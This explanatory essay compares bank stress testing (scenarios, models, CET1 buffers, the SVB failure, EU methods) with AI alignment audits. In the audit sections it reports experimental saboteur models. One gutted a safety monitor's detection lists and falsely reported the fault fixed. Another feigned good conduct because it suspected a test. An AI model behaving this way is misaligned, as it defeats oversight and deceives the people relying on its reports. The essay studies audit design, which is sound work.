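# Bank stress tests as a precedent for common AI alignment audits

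## What is a bank stress test, and why compare it with an AI audit?

In a bank stress test, a supervisor describes a hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and works out how much each bank would lose and how much capital it would have left to absorb further losses. All the banks in the test face the same hypothetical crisis, so the supervisor can compare their results. US regulators ran the first such test in early 2009, during the financial crisis, and the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom now run them regularly.

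AI developers now do something similar to a bank stress test. Before releasing a new model, a company puts it into scripted situations, many of them designed to tempt or pressure it, and records whether the model lies, sabotages its task or otherwise misbehaves. Researchers call this an alignment audit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the company's adversarial audits under the heading of stress-testing. Bank supervisors have about seventeen years of experience giving competing firms a common test, including a long-running dispute over how much of that test the banks should be able to see.

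### Capital and the CET1 ratio

A bank funds most of its lending with deposits and other borrowing. The rest of the money belongs to its owners and is called capital, which equals the value of everything the bank owns minus everything it owes. When borrowers default, the bank's loans lose value and its capital shrinks by the same amount, because it still owes its depositors as much as before. The owners therefore bear the first losses, and the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) explains that the public funds that insure deposits are used only once the capital is gone.

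Some kinds of capital absorb losses better than others. The best is common equity tier 1, or CET1, which consists mostly of common shares and of profits the bank has kept. Nobody can demand it back. The amount of it means little by itself, though, since $6 million of CET1 goes much further at a bank full of US government bonds than at one full of risky loans. Supervisors therefore compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count more heavily. Under US rules government bonds count at 0 per cent of their value, most first mortgages on homes at 50 per cent and most loans to companies at 100 per cent. OSFI's *Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1)*, a plain-language page from Canada's bank supervisor, gives the formula:

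CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A hypothetical bank has $100 million of assets, $94 million of deposits and other debts, and $6 million of CET1. In a recession, it loses $3 million on company loans and $1 million on mortgages. Over the same period, it earns $2 million from its ordinary business, ignoring taxes, and puts the money into government bonds.

| $ million | Risk weight | Before: value | Before: risk-weighted | After: value | After: risk-weighted |
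|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 0% | 20 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | 40 | 20 | 39 | 19.5 |
| Company loans | 100% | 40 | 40 | 37 | 37 |
| Total assets | | 100 | 60 | 98 | 56.5 |
| Deposits and other debts | | 94 | | 94 | |
| CET1 capital | | 6 | | 4 | |
| **CET1 ratio** | | **10.0%** | | **7.1%** | |

The bank has lost a third of its capital but is still well above the US minimum CET1 ratio of 4.5 per cent. Its ratio falls by slightly less than a third because the written-off loans no longer count towards risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the ratio. Risk-weighted assets can also rise. Unsecured loans more than 90 days overdue carry a weight of 150 per cent, so if $2 million of the surviving company loans were in that state, risk-weighted assets would rise to $57.5 million and the ratio would fall to just below 7 per cent.

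Risk weights are rough, and banks know them in advance. Suppose the invented bank sells its soundest company loans and buys shakier ones that pay more interest. Its risk rises, but its ratio stays the same because both sets of loans count at 100 per cent. Something similar happened before 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service, banks held highly rated mortgage-backed securities partly because these paid more than other assets with the same weight, and the securities then lost far more than anyone had expected. US rules also set a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, as a backstop. A stress test addresses the same weakness in another way, by estimating what a bank's current CET1 ratio would become if a particular set of bad things happened.

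### The four parts of a stress test

Kathryn Judge describes the usual procedure in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a Microsoft series on what AI testing might borrow from older fields. The regulator provides one or more scenarios, the bank hands over its data, and the regulator's model estimates how the bank would fare. A bank that would end up too weak usually has to build up capital by holding back dividends and share repurchases. The procedure consists of a scenario, a model, a published result and a consequence, all of which are easy to see in the latest US test.

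The stress scenario is the hypothetical path of events that the test assumes. In the 2026 scenario from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2026), unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent, commercial property prices by 39 per cent and share prices by 58 per cent. This is not a forecast. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes its own scenario as a severe but plausible set of events that the Bank does not expect to occur.

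A supervisory model is a set of equations that projects a bank's losses and income from the scenario and the bank's data. For example, it estimates how many of the bank's credit cards will go unpaid if unemployment is 10 per cent. I skipped this step for my invented bank and simply assumed $4 million of losses. Most of the difficulty in a real test is in this step, and two competent modellers can project different losses from the same scenario and loans.

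In its 2026 test, the Federal Reserve projected that 32 large banks would lose a total of nearly $708 billion, and that their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent. It also publishes a table for each bank. American Express's ratio, for example, was projected to fall from 10.5 per cent to a low of 9.7 per cent.

The result of a stress test normally sets a large US bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold on top of the minimum. The 2026 test ran in full but did not change the buffers, because the Federal Reserve's Board had voted in February to keep the existing ones until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that took public comments into account.

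Regulators and banks divide the work differently in each jurisdiction. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (2026) writes the scenario and runs its own models on data from the banks. This is called a top-down test. In the European Union, the European Banking Authority, or EBA (2025), coordinates the test and writes a common method, while the European Systemic Risk Board and the European Central Bank design the adverse scenario. The banks run the scenario through their own models, and supervisors check the work. This is called a constrained bottom-up test. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England sets the scenario for the largest banking groups, seven of them in 2025, and uses both its own estimates and the banks'.

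### What a tester can disclose, and when

A supervisor can decide separately whether to publish a stress test's scenario, model and results. A complaint that the test is too secret, or too easy to prepare for, may be about any of the three. It helps to ask which one, and then to ask about the date, because "before the test" is ambiguous.

The UK test of 2025 shows why. The Bank of England published the scenario on 24 March and the results on 2 December, so the banks had the scenario for more than eight months before the results came out. They needed it to produce their own estimates. But the Bank was testing their balance sheets as they stood at the end of December 2024, so by the time the banks saw the scenario, it was too late to change those balance sheets by selling assets. The US timetable for 2026 had the same order, with balance sheets from the last quarter of 2025, a final scenario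 in early February and results in June.

Disclosing the model raises a different worry from disclosing the scenario, because the model's equations stay much the same from year to year. A bank that knows them can work out which of its holdings will look bad next year, in time to do something about it. EU banks do the modelling themselves, so they need the EBA's method. The Federal Reserve runs its own models, so US banks can take part in its test without knowing the equations. That is partly why the argument over secret models has been an American one. It reached a turning point on 30 September 2026, when the Federal Reserve's Board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on both its scenarios and its models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

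A supervisor can publish a stress test's results bank by bank, only as a total, or not at all. American, European and British supervisors all publish them bank by bank.

### The matching parts of an alignment audit

An alignment audit is a structured investigation of whether an AI model behaves in harmful or deceptive ways that its developer did not intend. It covers one model, and the developer often carries it out itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more broadly, to mean an outside body's verification of a developer's safety and security claims, including its systems and practices.

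One of the fuller public accounts of an AI audit comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company's audit would detect a model that was working against the company. The team trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. They ran a lightweight version of the standard audit on all five, and a researcher who did not know which was which had two hours to sort the saboteurs from the harmless models.

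The audit scenarios were about 700 short written instructions, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. In one, an engineer told the tested model that the service monitoring the company's AI outputs kept crashing and that fixing it was top priority. The service was running out of memory. The model, one of the saboteurs, left the memory problem alone and rewrote the code so that the lists of deceptive and self-preserving phrases came back empty. The service stopped crashing but could no longer detect anything, and the model reported that it had fixed the fault.

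The audit's counterpart to the supervisory model is a pair of programs. An auditor, itself an AI model, takes the written instruction and acts out the situation, playing the engineer and supplying the files. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on criteria such as misaligned behaviour. Although both are called models, the AI model being audited corresponds to the bank, not to the supervisory model. The programs' summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the damning transcripts of the other two were averaged with thousands of others. The researcher found those two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and classified all five models correctly. This was an easy version of the problem, since none of the saboteurs had learned to conceal anything.

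The counterpart of the published result is a finding, usually in the long document that accompanies a model's release. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos 5.1 was "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" in the company's automated audit. The counterpart of the capital requirement is the release decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places alignment testing at the stage when the company's own staff use a model, before its public release. In the Anthropic experiment, the researcher wrote of the saboteurs that he "would try hard to block broad deployment". That is a colleague's recommendation, which has less force than a supervisor's order to hold more capital.

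### Common scenarios for AI developers

If several AI developers tested their models on the same audit scenarios, would the results be comparable? Would the scenarios still be useful once the developers knew them?

AI test results are currently hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that laboratories often test different things, and that even when two of them report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or settings. Comparison is difficult even within a single company. Treutlein and colleagues call absolute audit scores meaningless because they depend on an arbitrary and deliberately hostile mix of prompts, so only comparisons between models given the same mix are informative. Even then, the result depends on which models are compared. Two of the saboteur models did not stand out from the two harmless research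 models. They would have stood out from the version of Claude that Anthropic was selling, but so would the harmless models.

Using the same scenarios for every model removes one source of difference between audit results, and it is feasible. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models on the same 904 scenarios and had an AI judge score them. Common scenarios don't settle who runs the auditor and the judge. If each developer used its own, the audit would resemble the European bank stress test, in which banks apply their own models to a common scenario, and someone would have to check each developer's auditor and judge.

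The dataset behind those 904 scenarios is public, so developers can see the scenarios before they train their next model. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a balance-sheet date is the day its training ends. A scenario published after that day cannot have shaped the model, just as a scenario published in March could not change what a British bank owned in December. But it can shape the next model, and developers release new models several times a year. This is why held-out scenarios, which testers keep from developers until they use them, are appealing.

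That kind of secrecy would not be enough, because an AI model can sometimes recognise an audit even in a scenario it has never met. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Bank stress testing offers no remedy for it, since a loan book cannot recognise a stress scenario. In one case, a supposed manager pressed one of Anthropic's saboteur models to break the deployment rules. The model reasoned that if the request was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later, and it then refused.

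## How does the Federal Reserve write its scenario and turn it into a capital requirement?

The Federal Reserve's annual test covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets, including the US arms of foreign banks such as Barclays and UBS. The biggest banks take part every year and the smaller ones usually every other year, which is why the Federal Reserve tested 32 banks in 2026 but 22 in 2025. A bank's stress capital buffer depends mostly on how low its CET1 ratio would fall during the imagined recession.

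### Unemployment comes first

In 2013 the Federal Reserve adopted a policy statement on designing scenarios. Its central idea is the "recession approach", which the Board restated in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Under this approach, the severe scenario should resemble US recessions since the Second World War, in which unemployment rose, incomes and output shrank, and inflation and interest rates usually fell.

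The staff start with unemployment. Most measures of economic activity move together in a recession, so they fix a path for the unemployment rate and then choose paths for the other variables that are broadly consistent with it. The 2013 policy has them raise unemployment by 3 to 5 percentage points. If that would leave the rate below 10 per cent, they normally keep going until it gets there. Ten per cent is about the average peak of the worst recent recessions. In short:

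peak unemployment = the larger of 10% and (starting rate + 3 to 5 points)

Unemployment was about 4.5 per cent at the end of 2025, so it had to rise by about 5.5 points in the 2026 scenario to reach the 10 per cent floor. The 2021 scenario began in the aftermath of the pandemic, with unemployment close to 7 per cent, so a rise of 4 points took it to 10.75 per cent, above the floor.

The floor makes the test countercyclical, meaning that it is harsher in good times than in bad. If the Federal Reserve always added 4 points to the unemployment rate, a starting rate of 3.5 per cent would produce a peak of only 7.5 per cent. Banks would then be tested against a fairly ordinary recession at the end of a long boom, when lenders have often become careless. The floor raises the increase to 6.5 points, for a peak of 10 per cent. In a slump, when many borrowers have already defaulted, the increase is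 smaller. Banks therefore have to build up capital while profits are high, and are under less pressure to raise it or cut lending when profits have gone.

The Federal Reserve added a similar guide for house prices in 2019. In the scenario, the ratio of house prices to disposable income per person must fall by at least 25 per cent, or by enough to return to its low point after the 2007–09 recession, whichever is more. The fall is therefore larger when house prices have risen a lot relative to incomes. If the low point is 100 and the ratio has since climbed to 150, it must fall by a third. If it has only reached 120, returning to 100 would take a fall of 17 per cent, so the 25 per cent minimum applies.

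The last three scenarios show the two guides at work, and also what they left open.

| Test | Rise in unemployment (points) | Peak unemployment | House prices | Commercial property prices | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.3 | 10% | −36% | −40% | −55% |
| 2025 | 5.9 | 10% | −33% | −30% | −50% |
| 2026 | 5.5 | 10% | −30% | −39% | −58% |

As actual unemployment drifted up, the rise in the scenario shrank by the same amount. House prices in the scenario also followed a smooth path. Commercial property and share prices moved erratically because no numerical guide covered them and the Board used its judgement. The 2013 policy explicitly allowed the Board to add features to reflect whatever risks looked higher than normal that year.

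A bank with many office loans could therefore see its result change considerably because of a Federal Reserve decision, even if its own loans had not changed. In October 2025, Federal Reserve staff asked the Board to seek public comment on guides for additional variables (*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, 2025). The Board adopted an updated design framework on 30 September 2026. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report by 鲍 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the final rules as largely the same as the 2025 proposals. Guides like these limit the Board's discretion and make next year's scenario easier to predict. This appeals to banks' capital planners but worries anyone who thinks banks will use the forecast to prepare for the test.

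### The 2026 scenario

The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) describes a 2026 scenario in which investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk and sell off risky assets, and markets stop working properly for some months. Households then spend less, companies cut jobs and investment, and a long recession follows in the United States and abroad. Interest rates on safe government debt fall throughout, as they usually do when investors are frightened.

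Companies' borrowing costs rise, however. The scenario measures this by the spread on BBB-rated bonds, the extra yield investors demand for lending to a company with a middling credit rating instead of the US government. The spread was about 1 percentage point at the end of 2025. In the final scenario it reaches 5.7 points, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. The Federal Reserve (2026) singled out corporate debt, along with commercial and residential property, as the areas of heightened stress.

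The Board also writes a baseline scenario, in which nothing dramatic happens, and takes its main figures from surveys of professional forecasters. In the 2026 baseline, unemployment never goes above 4.6 per cent.

The staff use a separate macroeconomic model to produce the paths of several variables, including GDP, disposable income, inflation and the three-month interest rate, so a modelling choice affects the test before any bank's loans are considered. The Board invited public comment on the 2026 scenarios before finalising them and received only five comments. One commenter complained of being unable to reproduce the Board's numbers from the documentation, and another called the severe scenario too harsh and implausible. None asked for a fundamentally different kind of scenario, and the final version was very close to the proposed one.

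### Extra shocks for the trading banks

A recession that unfolds over two years is a good test of a mortgage lender, but not of a bank that holds large quantities of bonds, shares and derivatives for trading, because such a bank could lose most of its money in a few days. The Federal Reserve therefore adds two components for these banks.

One component of the scenario is the global market shock, a long list of sudden changes in market prices (interest rates, currencies, share prices, commodities and so on) that the Federal Reserve applies all at once to a bank's trading positions on a single date. The test assumes the bank cannot sell or hedge those positions as prices move. In 2026 eight banks faced it: Bank of America, Barclays, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank's US arm, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo.

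The other component is the unexpected default of the bank's largest counterparty, the trading partner whose failure would cause it the biggest loss. Suppose a hedge fund owes a bank $2 billion on derivatives and has handed over securities worth $1.9 billion as collateral. The market shock raises the debt to $3 billion and cuts the collateral's value to $1.5 billion. If the fund then defaults, the bank loses $1.5 billion, compared with $0.1 billion before the shock. This component applies to the same eight banks and to Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, which do little trading of their own but hold very large amounts of securities for other investors.

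A single market shock can miss a bank's trading risk, because a bank that has bet on falling interest rates will gain in a shock where they fall. From now on, 鲍 reports, the trading banks will face two market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. This is an improvement as long as the two shocks differ enough, since the same bet would gain in both if both assumed falling rates.

The result also depends on the date of the trading positions tested and on technical assumptions. In the 2025 test, some banks' positions from late 2024 were unusually favourable because of "atypical client behavior", as the Federal Reserve put it (quoted in S&P Global, 2026). That did not recur in 2026, but total trading and counterparty losses fell from $42.4 billion to $37.1 billion, partly because the Federal Reserve had changed its assumption about how long banks would need to exit their positions.

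### The models

The Federal Reserve then applies its supervisory model, a set of 21 component models that each cover one kind of loss, income or expense. For example, there are separate components for credit cards, mortgages, company loans and commercial property, while others project interest income or the cost of fraud and lawsuits. The banks supply the data on standard forms, often loan by loan.

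Most of the loan models use the same basic calculation:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost if the borrower defaults × amount owed at default

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of credit card debt. In an ordinary two-year period, perhaps 8 per cent of it defaults and the bank recovers a tenth of the defaulted debt, so it loses 0.08 × 0.9 × $10 billion, or $720 million. If the model links unemployment of 10 per cent to a default rate of 18 per cent, the loss is $1.62 billion. The scenario raises mortgage losses in two ways. Higher unemployment means more people stop paying, and falling house prices increase the loss on each default because the bank gets less when it sells the house.

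The staff repeat these calculations for each of nine quarters, assuming throughout that the bank's balance sheet keeps the same size and mix of assets. In a severe recession, a real bank would stop lending and let its loans run off, which would protect its capital ratio but make the recession worse. The Federal Reserve wants to know whether banks could absorb the losses and carry on lending, so it doesn't let them pass by shrinking. It also assumes that they pay no dividends on common shares, and accounts for those dividends separately at the end.

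The Federal Reserve (2019) adopted a policy statement with seven principles for building its stress test models: independence, a forward-looking approach, consistency and comparability, simplicity, robustness and stability, conservatism, and the ability to evaluate the effect of severe economic stress. The same package of changes gave banks more information about the models.

The test is top-down because the Federal Reserve projects losses with its own models, independently of the banks. It applies the same equations and assumptions to every bank, so two banks with identical loans get identical projected losses. It also tries to keep the models stable, so that results change because the banks or the scenario have changed, and not because the staff have adopted a new equation. When two assumptions are both reasonable, the staff should be conservative and choose the one that gives larger losses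 or lower income. Finally, the models should capture the effects of severe stress, because a model can fit ordinary years very well and still be useless at 10 per cent unemployment.

These principles can conflict, because treating every bank alike can mean treating an unusual bank wrongly. A bank that thinks this has happened can ask the Board to reconsider its buffer. Morgan Stanley did so in 2025, and the Board cut its buffer from 5.1 to 4.3 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) then made matching adjustments to its models for the 2026 test. This made treatment comparable again, but one bank had to complain before the Board saw that the common model needed changing.

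### From the low point to the buffer

In 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced a fixed 2.5 per cent buffer, the same for every large bank, with the stress capital buffer. The formula is short:

stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

A hypothetical bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of CET1 capital. The table tracks its capital down to the quarter when it is lowest, ignoring taxes and any change in risk-weighted assets.

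| | $ billion | % of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 at the start | 60 | 12.0 |
| Income before losses | +20 | +4.0 |
| Loan losses | −30 | −6.0 |
| Trading and other losses | −4 | −0.8 |
| CET1 at the lowest point | 46 | 9.2 |
| Fall in CET1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Four quarters of dividends | 3 | 0.6 |
| **Stress capital buffer** | **17** | **3.4** |
| Minimum requirement | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| **Requirement before surcharges** | **39.5** | **7.9** |

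If this bank held exactly 7.9 per cent and the scenario came true, it would lose 2.8 points, pay out 0.6 points in dividends and end up at the 4.5 per cent minimum. The buffer is the amount that lets the bank go through the imagined recession, keep paying dividends for a year and still meet the minimum. Since the bank actually has 12 per cent, it has $20.5 billion to spare.

The eight US banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system must also hold a surcharge. A bank that drops below its total requirement can keep operating, but it faces limits on shareholder payouts and executive bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains.

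For the invented bank, each extra tenth of a percentage point in the projected fall raises required capital by $0.5 billion, which is why banks care so much about the details of the scenario and the models. This holds only when the buffer is above its 2.5 per cent floor. If the bank's low point were 11.0 per cent, the fall plus dividends would come to 1.6 per cent, and its buffer would still be 2.5 per cent. A slightly harsher scenario would then leave the requirement unchanged. Many banks are near the floor when projected falls are small.

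The buffer also changes from year to year, which makes it hard for banks to plan, so the Board has decided to average the two latest tests from 2028. Suppose the invented bank's projected fall is 2.8 points one year and 2.0 the next, while its dividends stay the same. Under the current rule, its buffer would go from 3.4 to 2.6 per cent. With averaging, the second year's buffer would be 3.0 per cent. According to 鲍, the Federal Reserve expects its reforms to halve the yearly volatility of requirements without much effect on their overall level.

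The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) objects that averaging is neutral only when results fluctuate. If risks are growing steadily, the average lags behind them, and so does the capital requirement. For example, if the invented bank's fall grew from 2.0 to 2.8 points, its buffer would also be 3.0 per cent, although the latest test alone would require 3.4 per cent.

### Why the 2026 results were so mild

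In the 2026 stress test, the Federal Reserve projected that the banks' combined CET1 ratio would fall by as much as 1.6 percentage points, then recover to 12.7 per cent by the end of the nine quarters, almost where it started. The projected falls were 2.8 points in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025. Different sets of banks took part, so the comparison is rough, but the 2026 fall is the smallest since the stress capital buffer began.

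The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026) break down how the projected fall in capital changed from 2025. Larger provisions for loan losses increased the fall by 0.2 points, and smaller projected gains on bonds that the banks might sell increased it by another 0.2 points. Net interest income, which is what banks earn on loans and securities minus what they pay on deposits and other borrowing, reduced it by 0.5 points. Other items contributed the remaining 0.1. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) traces the improvement to a higher floor for interest rates in the scenario.

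The Risk.net analysis *DFAST 2026* (2026) compared 30 banks' results with their previous tests and found that 23 had smaller falls in their capital ratios. It also found that 16 banks might have had their buffers reduced if the buffers had not been frozen. JPMorgan Chase had a larger fall, of 2.0 points compared with 1.5 the year before.

Higher interest rates raise banks' income but reduce the value of bonds they bought when rates were lower. The Levy Economics Institute argues that the stress test captures the income gain far better than the loss on bonds. A bank had failed because of such losses three years earlier.

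### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. While interest rates were close to zero, it put much of that money into long-term bonds backed by the US government or its agencies, which had almost no risk of default. Then, from March 2022, the Federal Reserve raised rates rapidly.

A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year is worth $100 if new bonds also pay 1.5 per cent, but only about $80 if new bonds pay 4 per cent. By the end of 2022, SVB's largest group of bonds was worth about $15 billion less than SVB had paid for them, and its total capital was about $16 billion. Accounting rules allowed SVB to keep those bonds on its books at cost because it said it would hold them until they matured. Its reported CET1 ratio was about 12 per cent, the same as the invented bank's. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion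 loss on the sale of some other bonds. Depositors took out $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

SVB had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. It passed $100 billion in assets only in 2021, and under the phase-in rules its first test would have been in 2024. Testing more banks might not have been enough, though. Hrung and Rothenberg (2023), in *Comparative stress testing in the U.S. and Switzerland*, cite commentators who said at the time that the 2022 test would not have revealed the danger even if SVB had taken it.

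The Federal Reserve published its 2022 scenario in February, weeks before it began raising rates. In the scenario's recession, short-term rates stayed near zero and the ten-year rate fell to roughly 0.75 per cent, which would raise the price of the bond in the example to about $107. The holdings whose losses brought down SVB would have gained value under this scenario.

Hrung and Rothenberg, who work for the American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, blame the design policy. If the staff must start with a sharp rise in unemployment, and everything else must fit plausibly with it, they will nearly always end up with falling interest rates. Since 1948, they calculate, the correlation between changes in unemployment and changes in the three-month Treasury rate has been −0.10, or −0.20 if the years after 2008 are left out. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the two always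 moved in opposite directions, in proportion, and 0 would mean no such tendency.)

A correlation of −0.10 is close to zero. It suggests only that rates fall slightly more often than they rise when unemployment goes up, not that a recession with high rates is implausible. The United States had such recessions in the 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation kept rates high. The Levy Economics Institute criticizes the Federal Reserve's scenario model for leaving out this case. The model treats inflation as a product of strong demand, so when demand collapses, inflation and interest rates drop. If an oil shock or similar event pushed up prices during a recession, the central bank might keep rates high, and banks would suffer bad loans and falling bond values together.

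Hrung and Rothenberg suggest starting some scenarios from a different variable, such as inflation or the yield on government bonds. That would help, but it would not be enough to identify another bank like SVB. If the Federal Reserve's models followed the accounting rules and kept held-to-maturity bonds at cost, a jump in rates would barely change the projected CET1 ratio. SVB collapsed because its depositors ran, and the test measures whether a bank has enough capital, not whether it could raise cash fast enough to pay depositors in a run.

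A common alignment audit would have the same problem. If its designers built the scenarios around misbehaviour that researchers had already seen, a good score would reassure the public about those kinds of misbehaviour but provide very little evidence about new kinds.

### Exploratory scenarios

The simplest remedy is to run more scenarios, but the Federal Reserve has reduced the number since 2017, according to the GAO (2024), which audits the government for Congress. One reason to limit the number is that each new scenario makes a bank's capital requirement higher or less predictable if every scenario can raise it, and banks will oppose that. Hrung and Rothenberg want alternative scenarios to inform a bank's managers without making its requirement swing from year to year.

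An exploratory scenario avoids this problem because no capital requirement depends on it. In February 2023, a month before SVB failed, the Federal Reserve announced one with higher inflation and rising interest rates. But it covered only the trading positions of the eight largest and most complex banks. SVB was not among them, and its losses were not in a trading book.

The 2024 version came much closer to what had happened. The Federal Reserve assumed that banks suddenly had to pay much more to keep a large share of their deposits while interest rates and inflation were rising. It tested this with a moderate recession and with a severe one. The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell by 1.1 percentage points in the moderate case and 2.7 in the severe one, close to the 2.8-point fall in that year's main test. In two further scenarios, five large hedge funds failed at once, and the biggest banks lost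 between $70 billion and $85 billion.

Some critics would go further and stop using the test to set capital requirements. 鲍 quotes Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, who considers the exercise increasingly hollow and thinks the Federal Reserve should instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and press for corrections. The drawback is that a supervisor who finds a weakness this way has to persuade or order the bank to fix it, whereas the stress capital buffer applies automatically.

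The 2024 exploratory results were also much less informative than the main ones, because the Federal Reserve published them only as totals. SVB had about $209 billion of assets when it failed, while the largest US bank has more than $3 trillion. If SVB had been in the 2024 exercise with the same bonds and depositors, its collapse would barely have changed the published figure.

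## How do the European Banking Authority and the Bank of England do it differently?

The Federal Reserve writes its own scenario, runs the models and sets the resulting buffer. In the EU-wide test, which usually takes place every two years, several public bodies share those jobs and the banks do most of the modelling. Like the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England writes its own scenario, but it combines its own estimates with the banks'.

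### The EU scenario

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is an EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. Its task force on stress testing designs the adverse scenario with the European Central Bank (ECB), which also supplies the baseline scenario. The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, so the same institution helps design the adverse scenario, checks those banks' results and decides how to act on them.

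The Federal Reserve's staff build a scenario starting from an unemployment rate, while the ESRB starts from the risks it considers most pressing, and in 2025 the main one was geopolitical. The EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test* (2025) describes a scenario in which conflict in the Middle East and new trade barriers push up energy prices and disrupt supply chains. Inflation rises, confidence drops and the EU enters a long recession. EU output falls by 6.3 per cent between 2024 and 2027, while unemployment rises by 5.8 percentage points. Share prices halve in the first year. Over three years, commercial property loses 29.5 per cent of its value and homes lose 15.7 per cent.

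Apart from house prices, these shocks are close to the Federal Reserve's for the same year. The big difference is in interest rates, which rise modestly in the EU scenario because inflation does, with long-term rates peaking at about 4.8 per cent. The Levy Economics Institute faults the Federal Reserve for leaving out roughly this case. The previous EU scenario, in 2023, went further and kept inflation high for all three years.

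A bank with Silicon Valley Bank's bonds might have looked healthy in the EU test, because the test mainly revalues assets that a bank already carries at market value, not bonds held at cost.

All the banks face the same scenario, but it sets a different economic path for each country. House prices fall further in countries where they looked more overvalued, and unemployment rises more in those that depend on trade. This is realistic, but it makes the results harder to compare. A bank can do badly because it lends recklessly, or because it lends in a country for which the designers set a harsh path.

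### What the methodological note fixes

The banks need detailed instructions to apply the scenario to their own books. The EBA provides these instructions in a methodological note, along with spreadsheet templates that every bank fills in. The EBA's *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), the draft note for the next exercise, is more than 200 pages long.

The European Banking Authority's most far-reaching rule is the static balance sheet. When a loan matures, the bank must assume it replaces the loan with a similar one in the same currency and of the same credit quality. It cannot assume it will grow, change its business or sell a troubled division, even one it has already agreed to sell. Loans that default also stay in default until the end of the scenario, whereas a real bank would recover some of them and sell others.

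The note then caps income and sets floors under losses and risk-weighted assets. In the 2027 draft, for example, income from trading on behalf of clients cannot exceed 80 per cent of its average over the past three years. Net interest income cannot rise in the adverse scenario, and risk-weighted assets for loans cannot fall below their starting value. The table applies these three limits to a hypothetical bank that earned €5 billion a year from client trading and €10 billion in net interest, and started with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, all of it for loans.

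| € billion, one year of the adverse scenario | Bank's projection | Limit | Figure that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client trading income | 4.6 | at most 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Net interest income | 10.8 | at most 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 194 | at least 200 | 200 |

The two caps remove €1.4 billion of income, or 0.7 per cent of the bank's risk-weighted assets. All three limits work in only one direction, so if the bank's model had projected client income of €3.5 billion, that figure would have stood.

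If most banks' projections end up at these limits, the limits determine the results instead of the banks' models. The EBA found that this had nearly happened with net interest income, where the banks' own figures were often close to what the constraints would have produced. In 2025 it therefore replaced most of those projections with binding formulas, so banks supply only their starting figures and the templates calculate the rest. It had already centralised fee income projections in 2023. The results became easier to compare and took less work to produce, but they show less about how each bank understands its own business. The EBA left banks some freedom over their hedging, where they differ most.

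In the EU-wide test, banks still project their own loan losses, except on lending to governments, where the figures are prescribed. Loan losses are by far the largest item in the test, so banks keep the most important judgement. The test has moved some way towards the American design, but it remains a constrained bottom-up test.

The EBA publishes the method before the date of the balance sheets it tests, and the scenario after it. For the 2025 test, Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2024), Hungary's central bank, reported that the EBA released the final method on 12 November 2024. The test used balance sheets from 31 December, and the ESRB's General Board approved the scenario on 14 January. A bank therefore had seven weeks to shed assets that the method treats badly in any recession, and longer to respond to the many rules that carry over from one test to the next, but it could only guess which recession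 the scenario would describe. The draft note for 2027 also limits how much a bank can improve its result once it has seen the scenario. Capital that it raises between January and March appears in a separate template and does not change its result.

### How supervisors challenge the banks' figures

A bank that models its own losses has an incentive to project small ones. Supervisors therefore review each submission, question the models behind it and have the bank revise its figures. The draft note provides for three submission dates. National authorities carry out these reviews in most countries, and the ECB leads them for the large banks it supervises. The EBA gives supervisors statistics on all the banks' projections. If one bank projects half as many mortgage defaults as others lending in the same country, its supervisor can see that and ask why.

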